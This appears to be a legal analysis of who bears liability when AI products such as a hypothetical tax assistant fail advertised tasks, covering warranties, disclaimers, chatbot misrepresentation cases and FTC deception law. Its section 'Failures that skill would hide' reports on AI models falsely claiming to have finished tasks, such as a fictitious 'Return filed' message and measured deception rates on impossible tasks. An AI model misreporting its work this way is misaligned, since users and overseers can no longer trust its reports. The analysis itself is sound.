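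It isn't clear which side of the judge's line a wrong answer falls on. A wrong tax figure is content the assistant generates, but a missing check that would have caught it looks like a defect in the app. Kumar and colleagues discuss a related verdict from March 2026, in which a California jury found Meta and Google liable for social media features that harmed a young user's mental health. They consider the verdict's focus on design a useful framework for AI, and note that AI systems may invent facts because of how they are designed. The EU's new Product Liability Directive avoids the debate by expressly counting software as a product.

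Even if a court called the tax assistant a product, the bakery owner could probably sue only for breach of contract, because her loss is purely financial.

### Can anyone warrant a system that is sometimes wrong?

A company can warrant a language model even though the model may answer the same question correctly one day and wrongly the next. A warranty is a promise about who bears the loss if a product fails, and sellers have long given warranties on products that sometimes fail. NCR could not avoid its promise by pointing out that 40% of installations failed. If a company advertises without qualification that its assistant prepares correct returns, it bears the risk that some will be wrong.

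If the seller hasn't promised a particular level of accuracy, a court has to decide what level was required. Jones Day notes that accepted practice in an industry may include "a permissible level of coding errors", which can become part of the agreement. A new kind of AI product may not have a settled practice yet. A court might compare the tax assistant with competing software or with human tax preparers, and the choice could decide the case.

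The company can avoid this uncertainty by promising an error rate, for example that the assistant will get no more than 2% of small-business returns wrong. This is a statement of fact that a buyer can test. Suppose an accounting firm checks 200 returns. At an error rate of exactly 2%, it should expect four wrong ones, but chance alone will often produce more. If errors are independent of each other, the probabilities are:

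| Wrong returns out of 200 | Chance of at least this many if the true rate is 2% |
|---|---|
| 5 | 37% |
| 7 | 11% |
| 9 | 2% |
| 11 | 0.3% |

Five wrong returns would be weak evidence that the company had broken its promise, while nine would be strong. The contract should state how many returns to check and how many errors count as a breach, or the parties will argue about statistics in court. It should also specify which kinds of return the promise covers and what counts as an error. In *TaxCalcBench*, Claude Opus 4 calculated a tax that was $3 too low, which would be wrong under a strict definition and acceptable under a more tolerant one.

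The company needs good evidence before it makes such a promise. *TaxCalcBench* contains only 51 returns, and a system that gets one return in 20 wrong would still have about a 7% chance of a perfect score. To promise that no more than 2% of returns will be wrong, with the usual 95% confidence, the company would need to test at least 149 returns without an error, and those returns would have to resemble its customers'. It would also need to test again whenever it changed the model.

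A promised error rate is of little use to the bakery owner, who has only one return. If her return is wrong, she may be among the 2%, and the company has kept its promise. She would be better off if the company promised to pay for the consequences of any error. If an error costs customers $1,500 on average in penalties and corrections, and 2% of returns contain one, this promise costs the company $30 per return, which it can add to the price. The company would also have a reason to look for latent capabilities in the model, since a prompt that halved the error rate would save it $15 per return.

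## Can a disclaimer undo what the advertising promised?

The company that sells the tax assistant can use its terms of service to remove a promise or to limit what it pays for breaking one. American sellers can disclaim implied warranties fairly easily, but they have more trouble taking back a statement of fact that helped make the sale. Courts often enforce limits on damages, however, so a buyer with a good claim can still recover very little.

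### The words that remove a warranty

Section 2-316 of the Uniform Commercial Code, as worded in the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Exclusion or Modification of Warranties*, requires a seller who excludes the warranty of merchantability to use the word "merchantability" and, if the exclusion is written, to make it conspicuous. A seller can exclude the warranty of fitness for a particular purpose without naming it, but the exclusion must be written and conspicuous. The wording "no warranties which extend beyond the description on the face hereof" is enough.

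Selling goods "as is" or "with all faults" removes both implied warranties, unless the circumstances indicate otherwise. They also don't cover defects the buyer should have found by examining the goods before the sale. A free trial of the tax assistant might count as an examination, but a trial on an easy return would not reveal that the model gets a harder rule wrong.

A term is conspicuous if a reasonable person ought to have noticed it. In *Contract and Commercial Law Challenges with AI Products and Services*, Fortnow and Kim write that courts look at the size and colour of the type, where the term appears and how it is worded. They point out that bold type on a one-page paper contract is very different from bold type behind a link.

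Some states protect consumers further. In Vermont, a seller of new consumer goods or services can't disclaim the implied warranties at all, as FindLaw's *Exclusion or modification of warranties* shows. California requires anyone selling consumer goods "as is" to attach a plain notice that the buyer bears the entire risk.

### Why an express warranty is harder to remove

If a seller makes an express warranty and also disclaims it, a court must first try to read the two as consistent. If no reasonable reading reconciles them, the disclaimer has no effect. This rule in the code is meant to protect buyers from "unexpected and unbargained language of disclaimer".

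Suppose the tax company advertises that its assistant prepares and files small-business returns, but its terms exclude "all warranties, express or implied". The exclusion cannot be reconciled with the advertised promise, so the advertisement should prevail. The result would be different if the advertisement itself said that the assistant does not handle businesses with foreign income, because the company would then have promised less and a court would have no contradiction to resolve.

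The protection has a large gap because it is subject to the parol evidence rule. When the parties have put their final agreement in writing, this rule bars them from using earlier statements to contradict it. Companies often add an "entire agreement" clause, also called a merger clause, so that the written terms count as final. Fortnow and Kim warn that combining this clause with a no-warranty clause may effectively exclude an express warranty. They cite two federal trial court decisions, one about a recreational vehicle and one about a truck, in which buyers lost express warranty claims for this reason.

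The bakery owner would therefore do better to rely on words in the contract than on an advertisement she saw a month earlier. If the checkout page or her order confirmation describes the product as "Small-business tax preparation and filing", the company can hardly argue that the description isn't part of the agreement. She could also argue that the terms of service were not meant as a complete record, since they do not describe what she was buying. Neither argument is certain to succeed. A national advertising campaign could count for less than one line on a receipt. This seems odd, because the rule was meant for disputes over what somebody said before signing, and advertising leaves much better evidence than conversations do.

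### Magnuson-Moss

The Magnuson-Moss Warranty Act, a federal law of 1975, bars a supplier from disclaiming the implied warranties on a consumer product if it gives any written warranty or sells the consumer a service contract within 90 days of the sale. If the written warranty is a limited one, the supplier may restrict the implied warranties to the same period, as long as the period is reasonable and the restriction is clear and prominent.

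The Act doesn't require a written warranty. A company that gives none can still sell "as is" where state law allows it, so a cautious seller has a reason to promise nothing in writing.

The Act would probably not help the bakery owner even if the company gave her a written accuracy guarantee. It covers tangible property that people normally use for personal, family or household purposes, and she bought an online service for a business. It would much more clearly cover a household robot with a built-in AI assistant.

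### A car, a box and a construction bid

Three American cases show how much depends on when the buyer sees the terms and what they take away.

In 1955 Claus Henningsen bought a new Plymouth for his wife, Helen. Ten days after delivery, the steering wheel spun in her hands and the car hit a wall. A clause in the several inches of fine print on the back of the purchase order limited the manufacturer's obligation to replacing defective parts for 90 days or 4,000 miles, and excluded all other warranties.

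In *Henningsen v. Bloomfield Motors* (1960), the Supreme Court of New Jersey held that a car warranty clause limiting the buyer to replacement parts was void because it violated public policy. The large American car manufacturers all used the same form, so a buyer who disliked the clause could not get better terms from a competitor. An ordinary buyer would not have understood that a promise to replace parts took away any claim for injuries.

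The software case *Step-Saver v. Wyse* (1991) concerned the timing of a disclaimer. Step-Saver sold computer systems to small offices and ordered copies of a program by telephone. The software company accepted each order, then shipped the program in a box with a licence printed on top. The licence disclaimed almost every warranty and said that anyone who opened the box agreed to it. When the systems did not work properly, Step-Saver's customers complained and some sued.

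The Third Circuit held that the licence was not part of the contract. The companies had already agreed on the sale by telephone, and the box-top terms were a proposal to change the deal substantially. Step-Saver did not accept that proposal just by opening the box. It had twice refused to sign similar terms, and the software company had kept selling to it. The court sent the warranty claims back for trial.

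*M.A. Mortenson v. Timberline* (2000) is the closest of the three to the bakery owner's case, because in both a program produced a wrong number. Mortenson, a construction contractor, used Timberline's software to prepare a bid for work on a Seattle hospital. The program displayed error messages on the day of the deadline, but Mortenson submitted the bid. The company won the contract, then found its bid was about $1.95 million too low. Timberline already knew of the bug and had given a corrected version to some customers.

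Timberline's licence limited damages to the price of the software. The Supreme Court of Washington enforced that limit, although Mortenson said it had not seen the licence when it ordered the software. The court reasoned that software companies commonly supply terms with the product, and that Mortenson accepted Timberline's terms by installing and using the software. It treated *Step-Saver* as different because the buyer in that case had refused such terms. It also found that a limit like this between two businesses was not unconscionable (grossly unfair). One judge dissented because he thought the purchase order was already a complete contract.

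The owner accepted the tax company's terms with a click before she paid, so *Step-Saver* probably doesn't help her unless the company hid the terms or changed them later. *Henningsen* helps a little, because she could not negotiate either, but courts are more willing to protect an injured consumer than a business that lost money. Under a limit like Timberline's, she could recover at most the $300 she paid for the year. In the earlier example, where a working service would have cost $900, the limit would reduce her damages from $800 to $300. It would also leave her to pay the late-filing penalties herself.

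A limit on remedies can still fail, as NCR's repairs-only clause did in *Chatlos*. Sellers of consumer goods also have great difficulty excluding damages for personal injury, because the code presumes such an exclusion is unconscionable.

### Rights that a consumer cannot sign away

In Britain and the EU, many of these clauses would not bind a consumer. Under the UK's Consumer Rights Act 2015, a trader can't exclude the Act's rules on the description, quality and fitness for purpose of digital content. If the law classes an online assistant as a service, the trader can't exclude the duty to take reasonable care or cap its liability below the price. Other terms must be fair. A term in a standard contract is unfair if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance to the consumer's disadvantage. Britain took this test from a 1993 EU directive.

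EU Directive 2019/770 has similar protections for digital products, but it lets a consumer accept that a particular characteristic falls short of what people normally expect. The trader must specifically point out the shortfall, and the consumer must agree to it separately. A box that the customer must tick to accept that the assistant cannot calculate depreciation might meet these conditions, but a general warning that "AI can make mistakes" would not. The rule is useful in practice because a company has to find out what its product can't do before it can rely on the exception.

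British businesses have weaker protection, but a limit on liability in a supplier's standard terms must still be reasonable. In *St Albans*, ICL's contract limited its liability to £100,000. The courts refused to apply the limit, partly because ICL was a much larger organisation with £50 million of insurance. An English bakery with a tax assistant could make a similar argument, which would be harder for an American bakery under *Mortenson*.

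AI companies already adapt to these rules. OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* apply in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. In its *Terms of Use updates*, OpenAI commits to "reasonable skill and care" and acknowledges that consumers in the European Economic Area have a legal guarantee covering its services.

### What AI companies advertise and what they disclaim

American users of the large chatbots get much less. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) provide the services "as is", without express or implied warranties. Users agree not to treat output as their only source of facts or as a substitute for professional advice, and to check it before they use or share it. The terms also contain an entire-agreement clause. Separate terms apply to businesses.

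Anthropic tells consumers not to rely on outputs or actions "without independently confirming their accuracy". It also provides the service "as is", according to *Anthropic Consumer Terms*, a page by ConductAtlas, a company that tracks changes to online terms. In August 2023, Fortnow and Kim found that Google's general terms excluded any warranty of accuracy, reliability or "ability to meet your needs".

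Microsoft (2025) went furthest, writing in its Copilot terms effective October 2025 that "Copilot is for entertainment purposes only" and that people should not rely on it for important advice. Microsoft's general consumer agreement of September 2026 limits damages to one month's fee, according to ConductAtlas' *Microsoft Copilot Terms of Service*.

The last column of the table assumes that a customer has paid $20 a month for a year.

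| Company | Limit on damages | Most this customer could recover |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (January 2026) | 12 months' fees or $100, whichever is greater | $240 |
| Anthropic (2026) | Six months' payments or $100, whichever is greater | $120 |
| Google (August 2023) | Fees paid or $200, whichever is greater | $240 |
| Microsoft (September 2026) | One month's fee, or $10 if the service is free | $20 |

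The entertainment clause attracted attention in April 2026. The Next Web's *Microsoft calls Copilot 'entertainment only' while charging $30 a month for it* (2026) contrasted it with Microsoft's marketing of Copilot as a co-worker. The contrast is slightly unfair, because $30 a month is the price of Microsoft 365 Copilot, the business version, which the terms containing the clause don't cover by default. Microsoft nevertheless confirmed that the terms needed updating, according to ITPro's *'That language is no longer reflective of how Copilot is used today'*, and told Windows Latest that Copilot was meant for all uses (*Microsoft denies Copilot is only for entertainment purpose*, 2026).

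It is not clear whether Microsoft has since removed the clause. In its summary of the September 2026 changes to the general agreement, Microsoft (2026) mentions only that it renamed the Copilot section and clarified which versions the agreement covers. But the company has changed how it describes the product. On the Copilot home page in November, Microsoft called it "AI built to help you get things done". In a transparency note from the same month, Microsoft (2026) presents Copilot as a tool for research, shopping, study, and drafting and sending email, and defines good performance as an application that "performs as users expect". Microsoft's terms give users no warranty that Copilot will do so.

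Much of this advertising would not create an express warranty anyway. "Get things done" is sales talk. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it promised "expert-level intelligence in everyone's hands", which is also hard to test. OpenAI also called GPT-5 its best model yet for health questions, but added in the same announcement that ChatGPT does not replace a medical professional, so the advertising and the terms agreed on that point. In November 2025, Anthropic described Claude Opus 4.5 as the best model in the world for coding. That is more specific, but it is a claim about ranking, not a promise that the model will complete any particular program. Google introduced Deep Research in 2024 as a way to explore complex topics on a user's behalf and produce a report, which describes a job but doesn't state a level of accuracy.

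Microsoft's statement that Copilot can run code "to complete complex calculations" is closer to a promise a buyer could enforce, and so is a product name, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT for Healthcare. OpenAI's *Service Terms* require that product's users to verify the information and not to rely mainly on the output when they make decisions about a patient. A doctor has the training to do this, but the same instruction would be nearly useless to the bakery owner, who can't check a return herself. If the company told her to verify every figure, it would be asking her to do the job it had advertised.

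Disclaimers are also a poor guide to which products are unreliable. Fortnow and Kim note that Google's terms applied the same "as is" clause to its spreadsheet program, Google Sheets, although Sheets rarely makes calculation errors. Even a customer who read the terms could not tell from them that a chatbot should be trusted less than a spreadsheet.

### A warning that worked

Warnings did help OpenAI in *Walters v. OpenAI*, which a Georgia trial court decided in May 2025. Frederick Riehl, a journalist who covers guns, had asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit by a gun-rights group. When he pasted in parts of the complaint, he got accurate summaries. When he gave it a link to the complaint instead, ChatGPT told him that it could not open links, but later produced a summary anyway. That summary included a made-up claim that Mark Walters, a radio host with no connection to the lawsuit, had embezzled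 money from the group. Riehl found within about an hour and a half that the claim was false and never published it, but Walters sued OpenAI for defamation.

The court ruled for OpenAI without a trial, on several grounds. A statement is defamatory only if a reasonable reader would take it as a statement of fact. ChatGPT had warned Riehl about its limits, OpenAI's terms and notices explained that output could be wrong, and Riehl had the real complaint and didn't believe the story. Walters had also failed to show that OpenAI was at fault, or that he had suffered harm for which he could be awarded damages.

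These grounds do not carry over well to a warranty claim. Walters was not a customer, and OpenAI had promised him nothing. His case depended on how one sceptical journalist understood one answer, whereas a warranty claim depends on what the seller told the buyer before the sale. He also had to prove fault, which a warranty claim does not require. The warnings would matter to the bakery owner mainly if they changed what she could reasonably expect from the tax assistant. A message that the model can't open a particular link is specific enough to do that, but "may contain errors" under an advertisement for finished tax returns is much less likely to. The Walters ruling is a state trial court's decision on defamation and does not bind other courts on this question.

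### Do people read the terms or notice the warnings?

Almost nobody reads standard terms. In *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014) tracked the browsing of 48,154 households on the sites of 90 software companies. Only one or two shoppers in a thousand opened the licence agreement, and most of them left too quickly to have read much of it. This is good evidence because the researchers recorded what people did with their own money and time.

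Experiments also suggest that few people read the terms they accept. In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (2018), Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 students to join an invented social network. The terms took at least 15 minutes to read, but the students who opened them spent an average of 51 seconds on them. One clause required users to hand over their first-born child as payment, and 98% of the students did not mention it when asked about concerns. Students who join a network for a study have little at stake, so the figure might be lower for a business choosing tax software. Fortnow and Kim cite another study in which over 95% of participants did not read the contract.

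A disclaimer can affect people who don't read it until something goes wrong. In *Consumer Psychology and the Problem of Fine-Print Fraud* (2020), Furth-Matzkin and Sommers described to participants sales in which a seller lied about a product and the written contract contradicted the lie. Participants tended to think the buyer was bound by what she had signed, although the law often protects deceived buyers. The bakery owner might read "as is" after her return goes wrong and give up a claim she could have won.

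Users are more likely to see a warning beside an answer than one in the terms of service, but AI models have largely stopped including such warnings when they answer medical questions. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) tested models released between 2022 and 2025 on 500 health questions and 1,500 medical images (mammograms, chest X-rays and photographs of skin conditions). They counted how many answers included a statement that the model was not a doctor or could not give medical advice. The share fell from 26.3% in 2022 to 0.97% in 2025 for text questions, and from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025 for images.

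The study measured what models wrote, not how people reacted, so it does not show that the missing warnings misled anyone. People may also learn to ignore a warning that appears under every answer. But the absence of warnings weakens the defence that users were warned. If a company's terms tell people not to use its chatbot for medical advice, but the chatbot interprets an X-ray without a warning, the company is giving users two different messages, and they will see only the chatbot's answer.

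### Should standard terms be able to change who pays?

Fortnow and Kim would go much further than section 2-316. They argue that courts should not enforce the standard terms of AI products as contracts, except for the parts that license the product and set rules for its use. The code lets buyers and sellers change its default rules because it assumes they have bargained, but a user who clicks "I agree" has not. In their view, unread terms written by one side are company policies, and the ordinary rules of warranty and product liability should apply despite them.

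They also worry that if a company can use a disclaimer to make users bear the losses from its product's errors, it has less reason to test the product before release. They see this as a particular danger with generative AI, which produces its own content and can therefore cause harm that the user neither asked for nor contributed to.

Defenders of standard terms reply that customers pay for legal protection through higher prices. Suppose a chatbot company has 100 customers. Ninety use it for recipes and emails, and its errors cost each of them $1 a year. Ten use it for contracts and tax, and its errors cost each of them $200. If the company had to compensate everyone, it would pay $2,090 a year and have to charge each customer about $21 more. The ninety would each pay about $21 for protection worth $1. A limit on damages keeps the product cheap for them, and the other ten can buy a service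 with a guarantee.

Judge Frank Easterbrook made a related argument about choice in *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), one of the decisions the *Mortenson* court relied on. The seller of a telephone database used a licence inside the box to offer consumers a lower price than businesses. He reasoned that without enforceable terms, sellers could not offer such different deals, and many consumers would be worse off. A similar argument applies to innovation. A small company can estimate the cost of refunding subscriptions but not the cost of covering every decision its customers might make based on an answer, and it may be unable to buy insurance for those decisions.

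An obvious weakness of the argument from choice is that customers rarely know what they are choosing. Some economists answer that a few careful readers are enough, because companies compete for them and everybody else gets the same terms. This seems optimistic when one or two customers in a thousand read the terms. Marotta-Wurgler (2008) compared 647 software licences and found that companies in competitive markets did not offer buyers noticeably better terms than companies with few rivals.

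The argument from price is stronger, but it mostly justifies limits on liability for uses that the seller never advertised. In the example, the company can't tell in advance who will ask about recipes and who will ask about tax. The seller of a tax assistant knows that all its customers want tax returns and run broadly the same risk. It could charge for that risk, as Magnetic presumably does with its accuracy guarantee, and still limit its liability if the bakery owner asks the assistant to value her business.

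## What if the AI system itself told the user it could do the job?

A company can decide what to promise in its advertisements and what to disclaim in its terms, but it doesn't write the assistant's replies. The bakery owner might subscribe because the assistant, in a chat on the sales page, answered "I can file this for you". In variant (d) she stops thinking about her return because the assistant displays "Return filed". Courts have begun to decide whether companies are bound by such statements, and they disagree.

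### A refund for a funeral flight

The best-known ruling is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. On the day his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt looked for a flight on Air Canada's website and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, which are reduced fares for people travelling because of a death in the family. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could still claim the lower rate "within 90 days of the date your ticket was issued". The reply linked to a page stating that Air Canada did not accept such requests after the trip. Moffatt booked two one-way flights at full price and applied for the lower rate six days later. Air Canada refused, although one of its staff later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

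Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was "still just a part of Air Canada's website" and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. Air Canada also pointed out that the correct rule was one click away. Rivers replied that the airline had not explained why customers should check one part of its website against another.

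He awarded $650.88 in damages, and $812.02 with interest and fees. (The award seems to be $20 too low. Rivers made two $10 slips when he added up the fares.)

Rivers decided the case as negligent misrepresentation, a tort in which someone with a duty of care carelessly makes a false statement, and another person reasonably relies on it and loses money. Moffatt, who had no lawyer, never used the term, but Rivers chose it because the complaint was about relying on the chatbot. Negligent misrepresentation fits the facts better than warranty, because nothing was wrong with the flights and the false statement was about how to get a lower price. Moffatt might have argued that the 90-day refund was a term of the contract, but the contract terms were in Air Canada's tariff, which the airline relied on without producing the relevant text.

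The choice matters because Air Canada, unlike a seller facing a warranty claim, could have defended itself by showing that it had taken care. It hardly tried, and gave the tribunal no information about what kind of chatbot it used or how it had tested it. An airline with good test records might have won on the same facts.

*Moffatt* carries very little weight as precedent, and no court has to follow it. The tribunal exists to settle small disputes quickly and cheaply, Rivers decided this one on written submissions, and an employee represented the airline. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a message to other law teachers, Hedley (2024) called the ruling "a low-level decision" with rather superficial analysis, though he expected many similar cases. *Proving AI's misrepresentations*, an article in the Canadian lawyers' magazine National Magazine, also doubted that the rules on AI liability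 would be written in small claims court.

### Later rulings

A higher court reached a similar result in May 2026. The German company Aesthetify offers cosmetic treatments by two doctors known from social media as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick. When somebody asked the chatbot on the company's website whether the two were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, it said yes and offered an appointment. Neither doctor had completed any specialist training, and two of the titles the chatbot gave them do not exist.

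A consumer association sued under the law on unfair competition, and the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ordered the company to stop making such statements. In the judgment, which Verbraucherzentrale NRW has published, the court treated the chatbot's answers as the company's own commercial conduct. Aesthetify objected that an outside firm had built the chatbot, that it worked autonomously and that its source material contained no false information about the doctors. The court replied that the company had enough control over the chatbot, citing the fact that an extra instruction and a keyword filter had quickly stopped the false answers after the complaint.

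The court held that the company had broken the law itself, rather than failed to prevent someone else from doing so, so it was liable whether or not it had been careless. The judges added that the company would have lost even if the law had required carelessness, because patients were obviously going to ask about qualifications and the problem was easy to fix. They left open whether a company is liable for false statements that a user provokes with loaded questions, and they allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice. The case was only about stopping the statements, so nobody received compensation for a bad treatment.

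In June 2026, a Munich court held Google liable for false claims about two publishers in its AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. *You can't blame the AI* (Heaton, 2026) reports that the court called the summaries "the defendant's own statements" and rejected the argument that users can check the sources.

The Hangzhou Internet Court in China reached the opposite conclusion. A man named Liang asked a general-purpose chatbot about applying to a university, and it described a campus that did not exist. When he objected, it insisted it was right and wrote, "If the generated content is incorrect, I will compensate you 100,000 yuan" (translated by City News Service in *AI chatbot promised user US$14,000*). It also suggested that he sue in Hangzhou, where he sued for 9,999 yuan and lost.

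*全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* (浙江法治报, 2026), a Chinese newspaper report, lists the court's four reasons for not holding the company to the promise. An AI system is not a legal person, so it cannot be the company's agent or pass on its declarations. The company had not used the model to express an intention of its own. Ordinary business practice gave Liang no good reason to rely on a randomly generated promise. The company had never indicated that it would be bound by what the model generated. The court also found that the company had taken reasonable care by displaying prominent warnings and using a system that looked up information before answering. It found that Liang had not proved any loss.

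A chatbot's statements can also help the company, as in a Dutch case involving the online bank Bunq. A customer wanted to stop an unwanted direct debit, and the chatbot suggested moving her money to a savings account. That account allowed only two withdrawals a month, and for more than two months she could access only part of her money. She claimed €8,159.66. Kifid (2026), the Dutch complaints body for financial services, rejected the claim because the chat record showed that the chatbot had mentioned her two remaining withdrawals straight after its advice. In its heading for this part of the ruling, Kifid wrote that the bank had warned the consumer. If a bank can rely on its chatbot's warnings, it is hard to see why it should not also be held to the chatbot's promises.

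American courts had apparently not decided a comparable case by mid-June 2026, according to DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026). California has passed a law, AB 316, that bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. DLA Piper sees signs that courts are in effect making companies strictly liable for what their chatbots tell customers. Strict liability describes the Hamm judgment fairly well, but *Moffatt* required a finding of carelessness.

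### Who speaks for the seller?

None of these cases was about an express warranty under the Uniform Commercial Code. A warranty has to come from the seller, so the owner would first need to show that "I can file this for you" was the company's statement.

She could argue that the assistant is the company's agent, like a salesman. The security writer Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders, whom Heaton quotes, think the law should treat AI agents this way. The Hangzhou court's first reason is a serious obstacle to this argument, because an agent is normally a person. English law has a related difficulty, because the traditional principles of misrepresentation depend on human intention and agency (Young, 2026, *When chatbots mislead*).

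The simpler argument is that a seller can be bound without an agent. The words on the Golfing Gizmo's carton bound its sellers although a carton is not a person, and *Moffatt* and the Hamm judgment treat a chatbot's text in much the same way. Nobody at the company chose the chatbot's words the way someone chose the carton's, but the code doesn't require a seller to intend a warranty. The company also chose to put the assistant on its sales page, where customers would ask what it could do.

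This argument should have limits, as a salesman's authority does. A shop is not bound if a sales assistant promises to give a customer the building. The Hangzhou result therefore seems right, since no customer would expect a free chatbot's operator to pay 100,000 yuan for a wrong address. A statement about the product's own functions is different, because the company deployed the AI assistant partly to explain them.

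An intermediate case would be a tax assistant that writes "We will pay any penalties if this is wrong". Magnetic guarantees the accuracy of its returns, so a customer could reasonably believe that a competitor does too. The Hangzhou court's point about business practice would then favour the customer.

### Before or after the bargain

If the assistant makes the statement on the sales page and the owner then subscribes, the statement can be part of the basis of the bargain. An entire-agreement clause could still exclude it, just as it could exclude an advertisement. But if she or the company kept the chat, she would have better evidence than most buyers who rely on what a salesman told them.

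If she has already subscribed when the system replies, the timing weakens her claim but does not always defeat it. Under the drafters' comments on section 2-313, if a buyer asks for a further assurance when she collects the goods, the answer changes the contract and needs no extra payment. A reply on her first day might qualify, but one in month five probably would not, although she could argue that it was part of the bargain when she renewed.

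"Return filed" fits warranty law badly because it reports a supposed event rather than describing what she is buying, and she read it long after she paid. Misrepresentation fits much better, because the message was false, she relied on it by not filing another way, and penalties built up as a result. American courts that limit buyers with purely financial losses to contract claims might still reject this claim, though some make an exception for businesses that supply information. The message also helps her with the warranty claim she already has from the advertisement. The code requires a buyer to notify the seller within a reasonable time after she discovers a breach or should have discovered it, and the company could hardly complain that she was slow when its own product had reported the return as filed.

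### Could she reasonably believe it?

The Hamm court rejected an argument companies often make, that everyone knows AI makes mistakes. It found that many consumers trust a computer's answer more than a person's, and added that Aesthetify would surely not have installed a chatbot if its customers distrusted chatbots. *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, an article on customer-service chatbots, asks why a customer would think she needs to fact-check one.

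The answer depends on what else the user knows. Liang had already told the chatbot it was wrong before it promised him money, so he could not reasonably rely on how confident it sounded. The bakery owner has no such reason to doubt the assistant, because its statement matches the company's advertising. She could not learn from a general warning about errors that the filing connection was broken.

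Applied to the assistant's possible statements, these rules give roughly the following results in the United States.

| Statement and moment | Express warranty by the company? | Misrepresentation? |
|---|---|---|
| "I can file this for you", before she subscribes | Probably, unless an entire-agreement clause excludes it | Yes, if the company was careless |
| The same words, months later | Doubtful before a renewal | Yes, if the company was careless |
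| "Yes, I can value your bakery", before she subscribes | Probably, and perhaps also fitness for a particular purpose | Yes, if the company was careless |
| "Return filed" | Unlikely | Her best claim on the message itself |

The valuation row changes variant (c), in which the company advertised no valuations. The assistant could still promise them in a single reply.

### Failures that skill would hide

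An assistant that cannot file a tax return but says so is at least honest. If it falsely claims to have filed one, it may also have an alignment problem, because making it better at filing would hide any dishonesty without fixing it.

Suppose the assistant displays "Return filed" after every attempt without checking the result, and the connection to the tax authority fails 5% of the time. Out of 1,000 customers, 50 get a false message. The company then improves the connection until it fails 0.1% of the time, and one customer gets a false message. The product is much better, but the assistant is no more honest, and the customer who still gets a false message has even less reason to doubt it.

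Researchers can measure the habit itself by giving a model impossible tasks. OpenAI did this for GPT-5 and published the results at the model's launch in August 2025. It used impossible coding tasks and questions about images it had removed, and it also examined a sample of ordinary ChatGPT conversations. The table gives the share of responses OpenAI counted as deceptive, for GPT-5 with extended reasoning and for its predecessor o3.

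| Setting | o3 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible coding tasks | 47.4% | 16.5% |
| Questions about missing images | 86.7% | 9.0% |
| Ordinary conversations | 4.8% | 2.1% |

OpenAI trained GPT-5 on tasks that were partly or wholly infeasible and rewarded it for admitting that it could not do them, so much of the improvement probably came from training in honesty and not only from greater skill. GPT-5 still misled the user on about one impossible coding task in six. The rates in ordinary conversations are far lower, presumably in part because people mostly ask for things the model can do, so a company that looked only at ordinary use would underestimate the problem. These models are more than a year old, but the problem has not obviously gone away. In the coding sessions that Tang and colleagues studied up to April 2026, inaccurate self-reports were a growing share of the failures.

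OpenAI's word "deceptive" would not fit variant (d) if the assistant was only passing on another program's false confirmation. The owner could still argue that the company was careless to display a confirmation nobody had verified. Either way, the company can fix the problem with a change no harder than Aesthetify's keyword filter. Ordinary software, instead of the model, can display "Return filed" only when the tax authority's acknowledgement arrives.

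## What have regulators done about AI products that could not do the advertised job?

The bakery owner can sue only after she discovers that something went wrong, and suing may cost more than she lost. A regulator can act before any customer complains. The FTC and several US states have taken action against companies over claims about what their AI products could do, mostly under laws against deceptive business practices.

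### What counts as deception

The FTC Act, a federal law, prohibits deceptive practices. In a policy statement that drew on its earlier cases, the FTC (1983) explained that it treats a practice as deceptive if

- a company says something, leaves something out or does something that is likely to mislead,
- the people it is likely to mislead are acting reasonably in the circumstances, and
- the point is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what they buy or do.

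The FTC doesn't have to show that the company intended to deceive anyone or that anyone was deceived. Nor does it have to show that anyone was injured, as Fair (2019) notes in an outline of advertising law. A claim is deceptive even if it would mislead only a significant minority of reasonable consumers. When a company aims its advertising at a particular group, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would understand it. For the tax assistant, that group is small-business owners, many of whom would not know which tax rules are hard.

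Like courts in warranty cases, the FTC generally ignores puffing, but it looks at the whole advertisement. It once objected to the phrase "electronic miracle" for a television antenna because the seller's other exaggerated claims made buyers more likely to take the phrase seriously. Fine print may not correct a misleading headline, since many people read only the headline. The "as is" clause in its terms would therefore help the tax company much less against the FTC than against the owner.

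The FTC also considers that offering a product for sale implies that it is fit for the purposes for which it is sold. A seller who knows it isn't and doesn't say so deceives the buyer by omission. This is close to the implied warranty of merchantability, except that the FTC can enforce it without a buyer having to sue.

Companies also need evidence for a claim before they make it. In its policy on advertising substantiation, the FTC reasons that people who read an objective claim assume the company has grounds for it, so a company without a reasonable basis misleads them even if the claim turns out to be true. How much evidence a company needs depends on the type of claim, the product, the harm a false claim would do, the benefit of a true one, the cost of testing and how much evidence experts in the field think is reasonable. A company that advertises "tests prove" a claim must have those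 tests.

Suppose the tax company starts advertising its assistant in January without testing it, and in June accountants find that the assistant is very accurate. The company still broke the law in January, although the later evidence might lead the FTC not to bring a case.

The standard also covers the false "Return filed" message in variant (d) better than warranty law does, because a statement can be material if it affects what customers do after the purchase. For example, the FTC once brought a complaint against Volkswagen over inaccurate instructions for fitting an oil filter.

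| | Warranty claim | Deception case |
|---|---|---|
| Who brings it | The buyer | The FTC or a state agency |
| What they must show | The product did not live up to a promise that the seller made or the law implied | A material claim was likely to mislead reasonable consumers, or the company had no reasonable basis for it |
| Must a particular buyer have relied on the claim? | In some states | No |
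| Usual remedy | Damages for that buyer | An order about future claims, sometimes with money for customers |

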